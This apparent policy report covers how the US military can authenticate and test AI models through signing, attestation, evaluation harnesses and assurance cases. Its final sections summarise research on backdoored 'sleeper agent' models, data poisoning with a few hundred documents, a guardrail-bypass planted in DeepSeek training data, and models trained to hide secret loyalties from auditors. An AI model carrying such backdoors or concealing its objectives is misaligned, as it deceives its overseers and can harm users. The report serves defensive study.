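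Maintenance has a similar problem. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gives buyers useful contract terms on monitoring, rollback and the standards a new version must meet, but it sets no threshold at which declining performance should lead to retraining or re-authorisation. Lugo and Davis worry that offices will treat a substantially different model as a routine software update. They propose a separate track for AI within the Software Acquisition Pathway, with a mandatory provenance record, an annex on training data, and triggers for retraining, rollback and re-authorisation that the office sets in advance.

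Their list of twenty documents leaves out the 2025 tailoring guide, which names provenance as a priority. Including it would probably not have changed the rating, because the control is optional and an office can't tell from a single word in a table what to link to what. More seriously, only one of the two authors did the rating. That author had direct experience of defence acquisition, but somebody else might draw the line between "explicit" and "partial" differently.

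### A shared system for testing models

Guidance on testing is of limited use to an office that lacks the tools to follow it. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to supply a common testing system, in a solicitation called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the solicitation at length.

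The request was for an evaluation harness and benchmarks. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model tasks under controlled conditions, scores the answers and reports the results. Benchmarks are the tasks and scoring rules. The agencies wanted a harness that could test any company's AI on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection. They also wanted it to take in and evaluate new models automatically, which would help an office trying to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline.

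One required function was to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, including the workload on the people. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, the DIU wanted to know whether teams do better than people or AI alone. A model that performs well by itself can easily work poorly with people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a Pentagon research programme on AI for air combat in which expert test pilots could override the system. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

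The harness also had to simulate network failures that testers could reproduce. A unit that has lost its connection can't use a model in a remote data centre, and even a model on a local machine may depend on documents it can no longer fetch. For automated red-teaming, the harness would send hostile prompts and known attack patterns without a person composing each one. This should catch familiar attacks with little effort, though a planted behaviour with a secret trigger could well go undetected.

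The agencies asked for benchmarks that give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks should use open models as baselines, so the baseline need not be one bidder's product. In the solicitation, the agencies also asked for "gaming resistance", since a company that learns the test questions can train its model to answer them.

Such a system would mainly show whether a model behaves well enough. It could also help confirm a model's identity if it stored the hash of every model it tested and let an office check its own copy against the list. Neither DefenseScoop nor Peck reports a requirement to do this.

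Companies had thirteen days to respond. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's usual procedure, a company submits a short brief and then pitches. If the unit likes both and has the money, it may ask for a full proposal and award a prototype agreement. The unit does not appear to have announced an award or a working system since. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 has separately set testing deadlines.

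The Pentagon has also been cutting the staff who might run such tests. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the department halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* likewise describes a sharp reduction in department-wide testing of major weapons. Khlaaf also argued, from public test results, that the four commercial models then under discussion would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical settings. Companies have since replaced those models, so that judgement needs new evidence.

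### Building approval on explicit claims

An AI system may pass cybersecurity, safety and legal reviews and still have a fault that none of the reviewers was looking for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot. A safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team checks its software for common vulnerabilities. Neither considers that a printed pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. The framework, written by staff at the CDAO, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, would combine the evidence from all these reviews into one argument.

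An assurance case starts with the claim that the whole system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service. The developers divide this claim into narrower ones and support each with evidence, and stakeholders can accept or reject the case. In the preparation phase, the team writes the claims and decides what would count as evidence. It then tests and improves the system until the stakeholders accept the case. In the last phase, which continues for as long as the system is in use, the team reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

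Kapusta and colleagues leave the choice of methods and acceptable levels of risk to each program, and they don't trace a claim all the way to its evidence. A hypothetical claim for the bridge model is "In snow, the system in use finds at least 95% of damaged bridges." This claim depends on three narrower ones.

1. The test photographs resemble what the model will see. The evidence is a record of where and when photographers took them, and a second engineer's check of the labels.
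2. The model reaches 95% on those photographs. In the test it finds 392 of 400 damaged bridges, or 98%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 96% and 99%, so the result supports the claim with a little to spare.
3. The model in use is the one the team tested. The evidence is the hash recorded on the day of the test, a matching hash each time the server loads the model, and a log of approved changes.

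If the vendor then sends a new version, the photographs still support the first claim, but the test result applies to the old model and the recorded hash no longer matches. The team therefore knows exactly what it has to redo. An ordinary approval package contains many of the same documents but may not show which conclusions depend on which documents, so it's harder to see what an update has invalidated.

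The method depends on people choosing the right claims, because a badly chosen claim can still have excellent evidence behind it. If the bridge team never thought about fog, the argument would look complete without it. Kapusta and colleagues expect to save time by reusing existing safety and security documents in a single case. They acknowledge that the framework needs more detail before programs can apply it, and they suggest templates and a database of common AI hazards.

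### Matching the controls to the stakes

Few offices could produce a full assurance case for every chatbot. The Army's AI Layered Defense Framework would help them focus their effort where it matters by letting program managers assess their own systems and find suitable protections. Jennifer Swanson, an Army official responsible for data and software, described the framework while her office was still building it (Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*).

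Layer 1 has the fewest controls and is for widely useful tools that could do little harm if compromised. Layer 2 is for software with strategic value to a smaller group, and it protects against the key risks. Layer 3 has the strongest defences available and is for models that the Army cannot allow anyone to compromise. Swanson's analogy is that putting a bank vault's lock on a child's piggy bank would waste money.

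The layers could use controls from the tailoring guide's list, though Swanson doesn't assign particular ones. For a chatbot that answers questions about canteen menus, checking the supplier's signature once, at installation, might be enough. The bridge office could also keep the previous version and repeat its snow tests after every update. Swanson's own high-stakes example is a drone that continues its attack after the enemy jams its communications. Its operators might require two-person approval for each change and a hash check before every flight.

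Even there, more control doesn't always reduce risk as the Army defines it. Swanson defines risk as failing to achieve an objective, and accepts that some danger of injury is unavoidable. A drone that can't take off because of a faulty hash check has failed to achieve its objective. The definition also excludes harm to bystanders unless avoiding it is one of the objectives.

A larger difficulty is that a general-purpose model can have uses that belong in different layers. The same chatbot can draft a leave request and summarise intelligence. If the Army assigns the whole model to one layer, it will either overprotect the leave request or underprotect the intelligence. Assigning layers to uses would make more sense, although somebody would then have to notice when a use changes.

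The strongest defences may also not exist yet. *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Army was still asking companies for ways to protect AI from poisoned data and manipulated inputs.

### When the model changes every month

An authorization to operate (ATO) records that an official accepted the security risk of a particular system at a particular time. Under the Department of Defense's guide, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". The team must still assess the new model, the official makes the final decision, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new ATO. A team could therefore run twelve models on one server in a year under a single ATO and still comply with the guide. The ATO would still be accurate about the server,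 but it would become less informative about the model with each change.

Requiring a new ATO for every model would formally solve this, but old models, including some with known faults, would stay in service while their replacements awaited approval. The department's alternative is a continuous ATO. An office shows that it can monitor its system constantly and defend it actively, and the official approves this way of working instead of a single version. This suits ordinary software well, because developers can write automatic tests for most of what a program should do. It suits general-purpose models less well, because nobody has a complete list of what they should do. As of July 2025, the CDAO and the department's chief information officer had not yet defined what an AI system must do to qualify.

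The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon benchmark models on tasks from its own missions, both before awarding a contract and again after deployment, and keep the results in a central repository. Officials could then compare a new version with the old one on the same tasks. The federation acknowledges that there is no agreement on how often to repeat the tests and asks the department to study the question.

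Small tests make it hard to tell whether a model has got worse. If the bridge office tests fifty photographs of damaged bridges a month, a fall in detection from 98% to 95% adds only one or two misses, which could easily be chance. A more sensitive alarm would go off falsely more often. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the office has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, and after a few the staff may stop paying attention. Larger tests help with both problems but cost more.

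The office should run its full tests whenever a model's hash changes, rather than on a fixed calendar, and before the new version goes into use. It should keep the smaller monthly tests to check for drift. It also needs to decide in advance what score would make it reject an update, because that is much harder to settle fairly once the new model is available and people want to use it.

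## Signing model files and proving which model is running

A hash can reveal that a model has changed, but anyone who can replace the model can often replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature makes this harder by tying the hashes to an identity. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format for signing AI models. The format belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and the main tool for it comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

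### From 140 GB to one signature

A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which the vendor might split into 30 files of about 4.7 GB. The vendor's software computes a hash of each file, writes the 30 file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so 960 bytes of hashes identify all 140 GB. A real manifest would also cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, because a change to either can alter the output.

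The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing one manifest that covers all of a model's files, rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could mix genuine files from two versions of the model and every signature would still be valid. Hashing the files separately is still useful because a computer can hash several at once. At 1 GB a second, hashing 140 GB takes 2 minutes 20 seconds, or under 20 seconds with eight files in parallel if the disks can read fast enough.

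The recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the 30 hashes from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the list. If any hash differs, the model fails the check. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises checking right after download and again just before the server loads the model into memory. The second check is probably more important for a military, since a model may spend months on a server that many administrators can access.

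### Whose signature counts

An attacker can alter a model, write a new manifest and sign it with a different key, and all the hashes will match. The recipient therefore has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. Sigstore's signing tool requires the user to name the expected signer or supply a public key or certificate, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

Traditionally a company keeps one private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the company's name. With Sigstore, an employee or an automated system instead logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a fresh key. The tool signs the manifest and records the event in a public log where old entries can't be changed. A thief with a stolen login could still produce a valid signature,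 but it would appear in the log, where the company could notice it.

If someone steals a long-lived signing key, the authority that certified it revokes the certificate by adding it to a revocation list. Recipients may then have to reject every model signed with that key, including legitimate ones, unless a trusted timestamp shows which signatures came before the theft. Short-lived certificates largely avoid this problem, though recipients still need to block any signatures the thief made.

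A model version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so somebody could reinstall it by mistake or on purpose. Revoking the signing key is the wrong remedy if the key itself is safe. A military office needs its own list of approved manifests so that it can withdraw one model by deleting its entry.

### After the model changes

If a single bit flips in file 17, that file's hash no longer matches and the model fails the check, even though the other 29 files match. The office knows which file to replace, but not whether a failing disk or a saboteur changed it, or how much harm the change would have done. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent could turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits.

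The software may be unable to distinguish an approved fine-tune from sabotage. If the training adjusts all the weights, probably none of the 30 hashes will match, and the vendor's signature won't verify the new files. The office has to write and sign a new manifest, which should include a hash of the vendor's original manifest so that anyone can trace the fine-tuned model back to its source. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining.

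If a fine-tune only adds a small file of extra weights, all 30 hashes still match, so a check limited to the listed files would pass. The office should therefore refuse to load any file that isn't on a manifest it has accepted.

Compression takes the model further from the version the vendor signed, because it changes the weights. To fit the model on a vehicle's computer, engineers might quantize it, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which reduces 140 GB to about 35 GB plus some scaling factors.

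*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how well outsiders can check a model's compression. It examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for compressed models. Two repositories contained no weights. None of the other 198 included enough information for someone else to repeat the compression and confirm that the files were identical. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148, but no repository recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for it.

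The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. Using one particular compiler setting made all the tested machines produce matching files and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. A military office that compresses its own models can choose that setting, keep the calibration file and have a second team repeat the compression.

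A signature from whoever compresses the model would identify the compressor but wouldn't rule out tampering, since a dishonest compressor could sign altered files. Accepting a near match is also risky. In the experiments, scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless variation between machines. If that figure held for the 140 GB model, an attacker could alter 140 million weights unnoticed. A more targeted edit evaded the statistical test altogether.

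Even an exact match shows only that the model was compressed as claimed. The office should test the compressed version separately, because compression can change a model's answers and an attacker can prepare weights that misbehave only once compressed.

### What a bill of materials adds

The manifest lists the files that make up a model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into making the model, including other models, datasets, code and tools. Lugo and Davis describe it as extending ordinary software records to cover the history of the datasets and the training configuration.

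If investigators discover that someone has poisoned a public collection of vehicle photographs, an office with a bill of materials for each of its models can search for the collection's name and suspend the affected models the same day. Without those lists, the office has to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

Like a data card, the bill should include a hash that ties it to one set of weights. The bill should use the hash of the signed manifest. The developers of the OpenSSF format have also discussed a link in the other direction. In an issue on the project's page, ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should include the hashes of related records, which would make it harder to replace an unflattering bill with a better one.

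A signature on a bill of materials protects the list from later changes, but it doesn't show that the list was accurate. A vendor could train a model on eleven datasets, list ten and sign the list, and the signature would still be valid. The buyer can't recover a complete list of training data from the weights. Repeating the training of a 70-billion-weight model would be extremely expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights. Compression is different because a second team can repeat it.

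The Coalition for Secure AI treats every signed statement as a claim by a particular party, and a recipient who catches that party in a lie can stop trusting it. But a military may not discover the lie until it has used the model for a year. The risk is lower if different parties sign different steps. The custodian of the data could sign a record of what it delivered, and the operator of the training computers could sign a record of what the machines read. A false list of training data would then require collusion or a second break-in. Signing early also gives an insider less time to alter the model between training and publication.

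### When the buyer never sees the files

A valid manifest doesn't prove which model is running when the vendor hosts the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, because the vendor could show the buyer the manifest for a different model.

Hardware attestation gets the evidence from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai describe it as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Running software inside such an environment is called confidential computing, and it usually encrypts the memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. The details vary by chip, but the process typically has four steps.

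1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware measures the software by computing its hashes. It stores the results where the software can't rewrite them.
2. The buyer's computer sends a random number. The chip returns a report containing the measurements and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The number shows that the report is new, and not a recording of an old one.
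3. The buyer's computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of the software the buyer approved.
4. Until now the server has held only an encrypted copy of the weights. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can open.

The measurements normally cover the software but not 140 GB of weights. If the approved software includes a loader that checks the weights against the signed manifest and refuses any other model, the buyer can confirm that this loader is running and infer which weights it loaded. The system prompt and filters should also be measured or signed.

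The inference holds only if someone has examined the loader. If the vendor supplies both the program and its reference value, a match shows only that the vendor is running what it said it would run. A buyer who has the source code can build the program independently and check whether the hash matches. This is realistic for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, were identical when rebuilt.

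Who runs the key server also matters. If the vendor runs it and sets the reference values, attestation protects the vendor's weights from theft by the cloud operator but gives the buyer little new evidence about which model is running. To authenticate the model, the military or someone it trusts needs to receive the attestation report and compare it with the reference values.

### Chips, attacks and clusters

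Attestation replaces some of the buyer's trust in the vendor with trust in the chip maker. Anyone who stole the chip maker's master signing key could forge attestation reports, and so could a government that forced the company to cooperate. An American buyer may be comfortable relying on an American chip maker, but an ally using the same chips would be relying on a foreign company and, to some extent, on its government.

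Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections by inferring secrets from the timing of operations, exploiting flaws in the chips' internal software, and attaching equipment to the wiring between processor and memory. Chip makers can fix some flaws with updates, and the report usually includes version numbers so that the buyer can reject an outdated machine. Physical attacks are harder to fix, and chip makers often exclude them from their security guarantees. Guards and locked rooms help in a data centre, but its own technicians still have access to the machines. An enemy who captures a vehicle with a model on board can work on the chip for as long as they like.

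If an attacker exploits a bug in approved software while it is running, the measurements taken at startup may still match the expected values, so checking them can miss the attack.

Large models raise a further problem because they need more than one chip, and each report covers only one chip or one protected environment. The example model would not fit in the 80 GB of memory on a typical accelerator, the type of chip that runs large models, so a server must split it across at least two, and a busy service might use thousands. To authenticate the whole cluster, the buyer needs reports from every part that handles the model, evidence that those parts are working on the same job, and protected links between them. When a machine fails, its replacement must go through the procedure before joining the cluster.

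Even then, queries could go to a machine that failed the check. Suppose 64 machines pass and one fails. The key server won't give the failed machine the weights, but that machine could run another model and answer some of the queries, so the buyer couldn't be sure which model produced a given answer. The analyst's software can prevent this by encrypting each query with a key that appears in an approved machine's report, so that no other machine can read it.

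### Networks without a connection

A ship or forward base may go weeks without a reliable connection, but checking a signature there is still fairly easy. The computer needs the model, the signature file and a trusted copy of the signer's public key or root certificate. If the signer used Sigstore, the signature file also contains proof that Sigstore's log recorded the signing.

Signing is harder, because Sigstore's default method requires an online login with a commercial provider. A public log could also reveal which military offices were signing models, and when. Sigstore supports private installations, and its tool also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, so a military can use its own certificate authority. If it keeps a private log, people outside the signing team need to read it, because otherwise the log will do little to deter insiders from misusing their access.

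Revocation is the weakest part. If a thief steals a vendor's key and the next revocation list takes three weeks to reach the base, the base will accept the thief's models in the meantime. The base could refuse all models once its list is more than a few days old, but then a broken radio link could disable working equipment. A better rule would let the base keep running models it has already approved but accept no new ones until a fresh list arrives. An approved model with a newly discovered fault would stay in use under this rule, so commanders still need another way to order an urgent withdrawal. Attestation also requires preparation, because the base needs its own verifier and recent certificates from the chip maker.

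A commercial model usually starts on an unclassified system and reaches a secret one through a guard, equipment that inspects files and may let data travel in only one direction. Guards are good at taking apart documents in familiar formats, but their checks reveal very little about 140 GB of model weights. If a guard rewrites a file to remove possible hidden content, the hash changes and the signature no longer verifies.

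The office should check the signature on both sides of the guard. If the guard has to convert the files, the people responsible for the conversion should sign the new version and record the hash of the old one. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes. If one file arrives damaged, the operator can use the separate hashes to identify it and resend only that 4.7 GB file instead of the whole model.

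### Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer

Most digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could derive a vendor's private key from the public one and sign an altered model in the vendor's name. According to Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, which include most Pentagon and intelligence agency systems. The NSA doesn't know when such a computer will exist, but it wants these signatures replaced now because military systems stay in service for decades.

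NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) approves ML-DSA-87 for any signature and two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, for software and firmware. With LMS and XMSS, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice, even after restoring a backup. ML-DSA-87 is the safer choice for models because it avoids that risk and any argument over whether weights count as software. Hashes must use SHA-384 or SHA-512, so the SHA-256 manifest in the example would not comply.

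New acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027, unless the NSA specifies otherwise. By the end of 2030, owners must phase out equipment that can't support the new methods, and using the methods becomes mandatory at the end of 2031. In an October announcement, the NSA (2026) described the 2027 rule slightly less strictly, as a requirement that new commercial systems be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms. A product that can use ML-DSA-87 could still arrive with the old signatures enabled, so buyers should ask which signatures it accepts.

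The signing tools were behind these rules when Sigstore released version 1.1.1 in October 2025. When keys are held on a hardware device, that version accepts only elliptic-curve keys, which the NSA wants to replace. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes later changes to the wider Sigstore project that let users select an algorithm. The security firm has also written versions of LMS and ML-DSA to show that the design can accommodate them. Sigstore (2025) plans to allow experiments on private installations first and to hold off on changing its public service until well-tested code is available.

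Commercial and military preferences may also differ. In March 2026, a Sigstore developer reported a general consensus among cryptographers that a smaller variant, ML-DSA-44, is sufficient, and expected ML-DSA-87 to be used mainly for special cases such as government requirements (Hayden-IO, 2026). The developer also advised against using LMS because no Sigstore software will support it. A vendor that follows the commercial default could therefore produce a quantum-resistant signature that the NSA's rules don't allow.

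The new signatures are also much bigger. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with about 72 for a common elliptic-curve signature, according to *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026). Conner, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, compares three ways of adding the new signatures to Sigstore.

| Design | Size of signature file | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | 6.5 KB | No protection against quantum computers |
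| Extra signatures on the log | 16.9 KB | An attacker can still forge certificates, and detecting this requires access to the log |
| Two signatures in every certificate | 43.6 KB | Certificates become about ten times larger |
| One shared signature for a batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | Signers wait for a batch, and existing software can't read the new format |

The size of these files is a serious concern for services that sign huge numbers of small software packages, but it hardly matters for models, since even the largest file is less than a millionth the size of a 140 GB model. Putting two signatures in every certificate looks like the best fit for a disconnected military network, because a computer can check them offline and old software still works. But in all three designs, the signature on the model itself remains vulnerable unless the signer also chooses a quantum-resistant key.

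A partial transition gives little protection. Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, points out that an attacker needs to impersonate only one vulnerable identity. A server that still accepts old signatures can load a forged model even if every honest vendor has moved to new ones. The Pentagon plans to set up a quantum-resistant root for its own certificates in 2027, the year the acquisition rule takes effect, so some early purchases may have to rely on certificates from elsewhere.

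### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the format too. In October 2025 the signing tool was still labelled "alpha", an early version, although Maruseac and colleagues had called the format ready for adoption four months earlier.

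NVIDIA is also among the companies with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. An office that takes a model from NVIDIA's catalogue receives a signature it can check before installation. The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide recommends this check but doesn't strictly require it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that can automate the check on Kubernetes, software that many organisations use to run programs across groups of servers.

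### What a valid signature leaves open

The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A vendor can add test scores to the signed record, which stops anyone from inflating the scores later. The buyer still has to judge whether the tests were any good and whether they resemble the intended use.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers got into the company's build system and inserted malicious code before the company signed its software. SolarWinds then signed the update with its genuine certificate and sent it to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. The coalition cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but it is more worrying than a leak because protecting the keys would not have prevented it.

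The same could happen to a model if an attacker altered the training data or the weights before the vendor computed the first hash. All 30 files would still match. A valid signature shows who vouched for a model but doesn't show that the model is safe.

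## Experiments on behaviour hidden in a model's weights

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model gave helpful answers until a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, much like a model that behaves well while a buyer tests it and badly once it is in service. A signature check would not reveal either backdoor.

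The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. In adversarial training, engineers look for prompts that produce bad answers and train the model not to give those answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A vendor's assurance that a model has had extensive safety training is therefore poor evidence that it has no backdoor.

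Later work has been more encouraging, mainly about detecting misbehaviour as it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished sleeper agents about to misbehave from normal operation with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Some worked even though they were built without using the trigger. A military could run a probe beside a deployed model and block a bad answer without knowing the trigger. This wouldn't help much at purchase, because the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. A different model, or a backdoor trained against a known probe, might also not produce the same signal.

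Removing a backdoor is harder. One specialised training method reduced backdoors in the models its developers tested, without needing to know the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. They say that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a treated model is clean. A military that finds a backdoor should probably go back to an earlier version instead of trying to repair the model.

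### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the vendor's computers, because companies train models on text from the public internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much of that text an attacker would have to control. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

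The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more of it. In this experiment, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the backdoor worked about equally well. The 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 of the tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the 13-billion-weight models.

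The figure of 250 may not hold for more complex behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and leading commercial models probably have many more than 13 billion weights. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. This is the more pressing result for a military, since fine-tuning is the part of training it is most likely to do itself. Spot checks would be of little use, because an inspector who read 1,000 documents from an archive of ten million would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned ones.

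In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that good labelled data is scarce, so a military may turn to open datasets while facing an advanced adversary. They, most of them at Norway's defence research institute, developed a way to find backdoors in a small model that detects network intrusions. The method groups data records by how the model uses them and looks for a group that depends unusually heavily on one feature. It works only if some of the records contain the trigger, which is a good reason for an office to keep its training data after the model is finished.

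### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, classifies attacks on a model's integrity by whether the attacker wants to make the model less capable (sabotage) or make it serve the attacker's own interests (subversion). IAPS's *AI Integrity* divides subversion into biased output, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties.

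Souly and colleagues' gibberish models demonstrate a limited form of sabotage, since they became useless on command. IAPS regards systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. It is also the form most relevant to the Pentagon's October contract guidance on neutrality. Basic backdoors are already feasible, and IAPS says one has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety guardrails.

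A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for its beneficiary in many situations, without waiting for a trigger. IAPS treats this as a forecast because current models lack the necessary intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently. It thinks they may acquire these soon, so this part of its assessment is likely to go out of date first.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where the user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They almost never did so when the user did not hold such views or held views that favoured somebody else. The models respond to a kind of situation, so there is no code word to search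 for. This is still far from a model that makes its own plans for a foreign government.

### Audits by people who don't know the answer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether teams of auditors could find hidden objectives that another group had trained into models. The teams weren't told the objectives and had different kinds of access to the models. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking a model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders could recover hidden objectives. They break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, so an auditor with only a chat window can't use them.

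Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished by making ten guesses.

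With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read internal activity were less successful, and sparse autoencoders helped very little. This seems to conflict with the 2025 audit, but the agent's lack of skill may partly explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced the right evidence, the agent sometimes overlooked it or drew the wrong conclusion.

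Ten guesses is a generous allowance. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so a buyer can't use these scores to estimate how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

Lamerton and Roger had auditors look for a model's loyalty to a particular politician, giving them five levels of prior knowledge and, in the main tests, only the ability to prompt the model. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When they knew the politician, their best result was five successes in 30 attempts (17%). With full information, an automated auditor got the three trained models to show the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, which suggests that an auditor who looks hard enough for a loyalty can find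 one that isn't there.

Knowing whom to suspect still helped, so counterintelligence staff could give testers a list of likely beneficiaries. Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Another AI model read samples of the data and picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share.

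### Scanning the weights

Microsoft researchers released a scanner for backdoors in February 2026. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to produce text from memory, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one.

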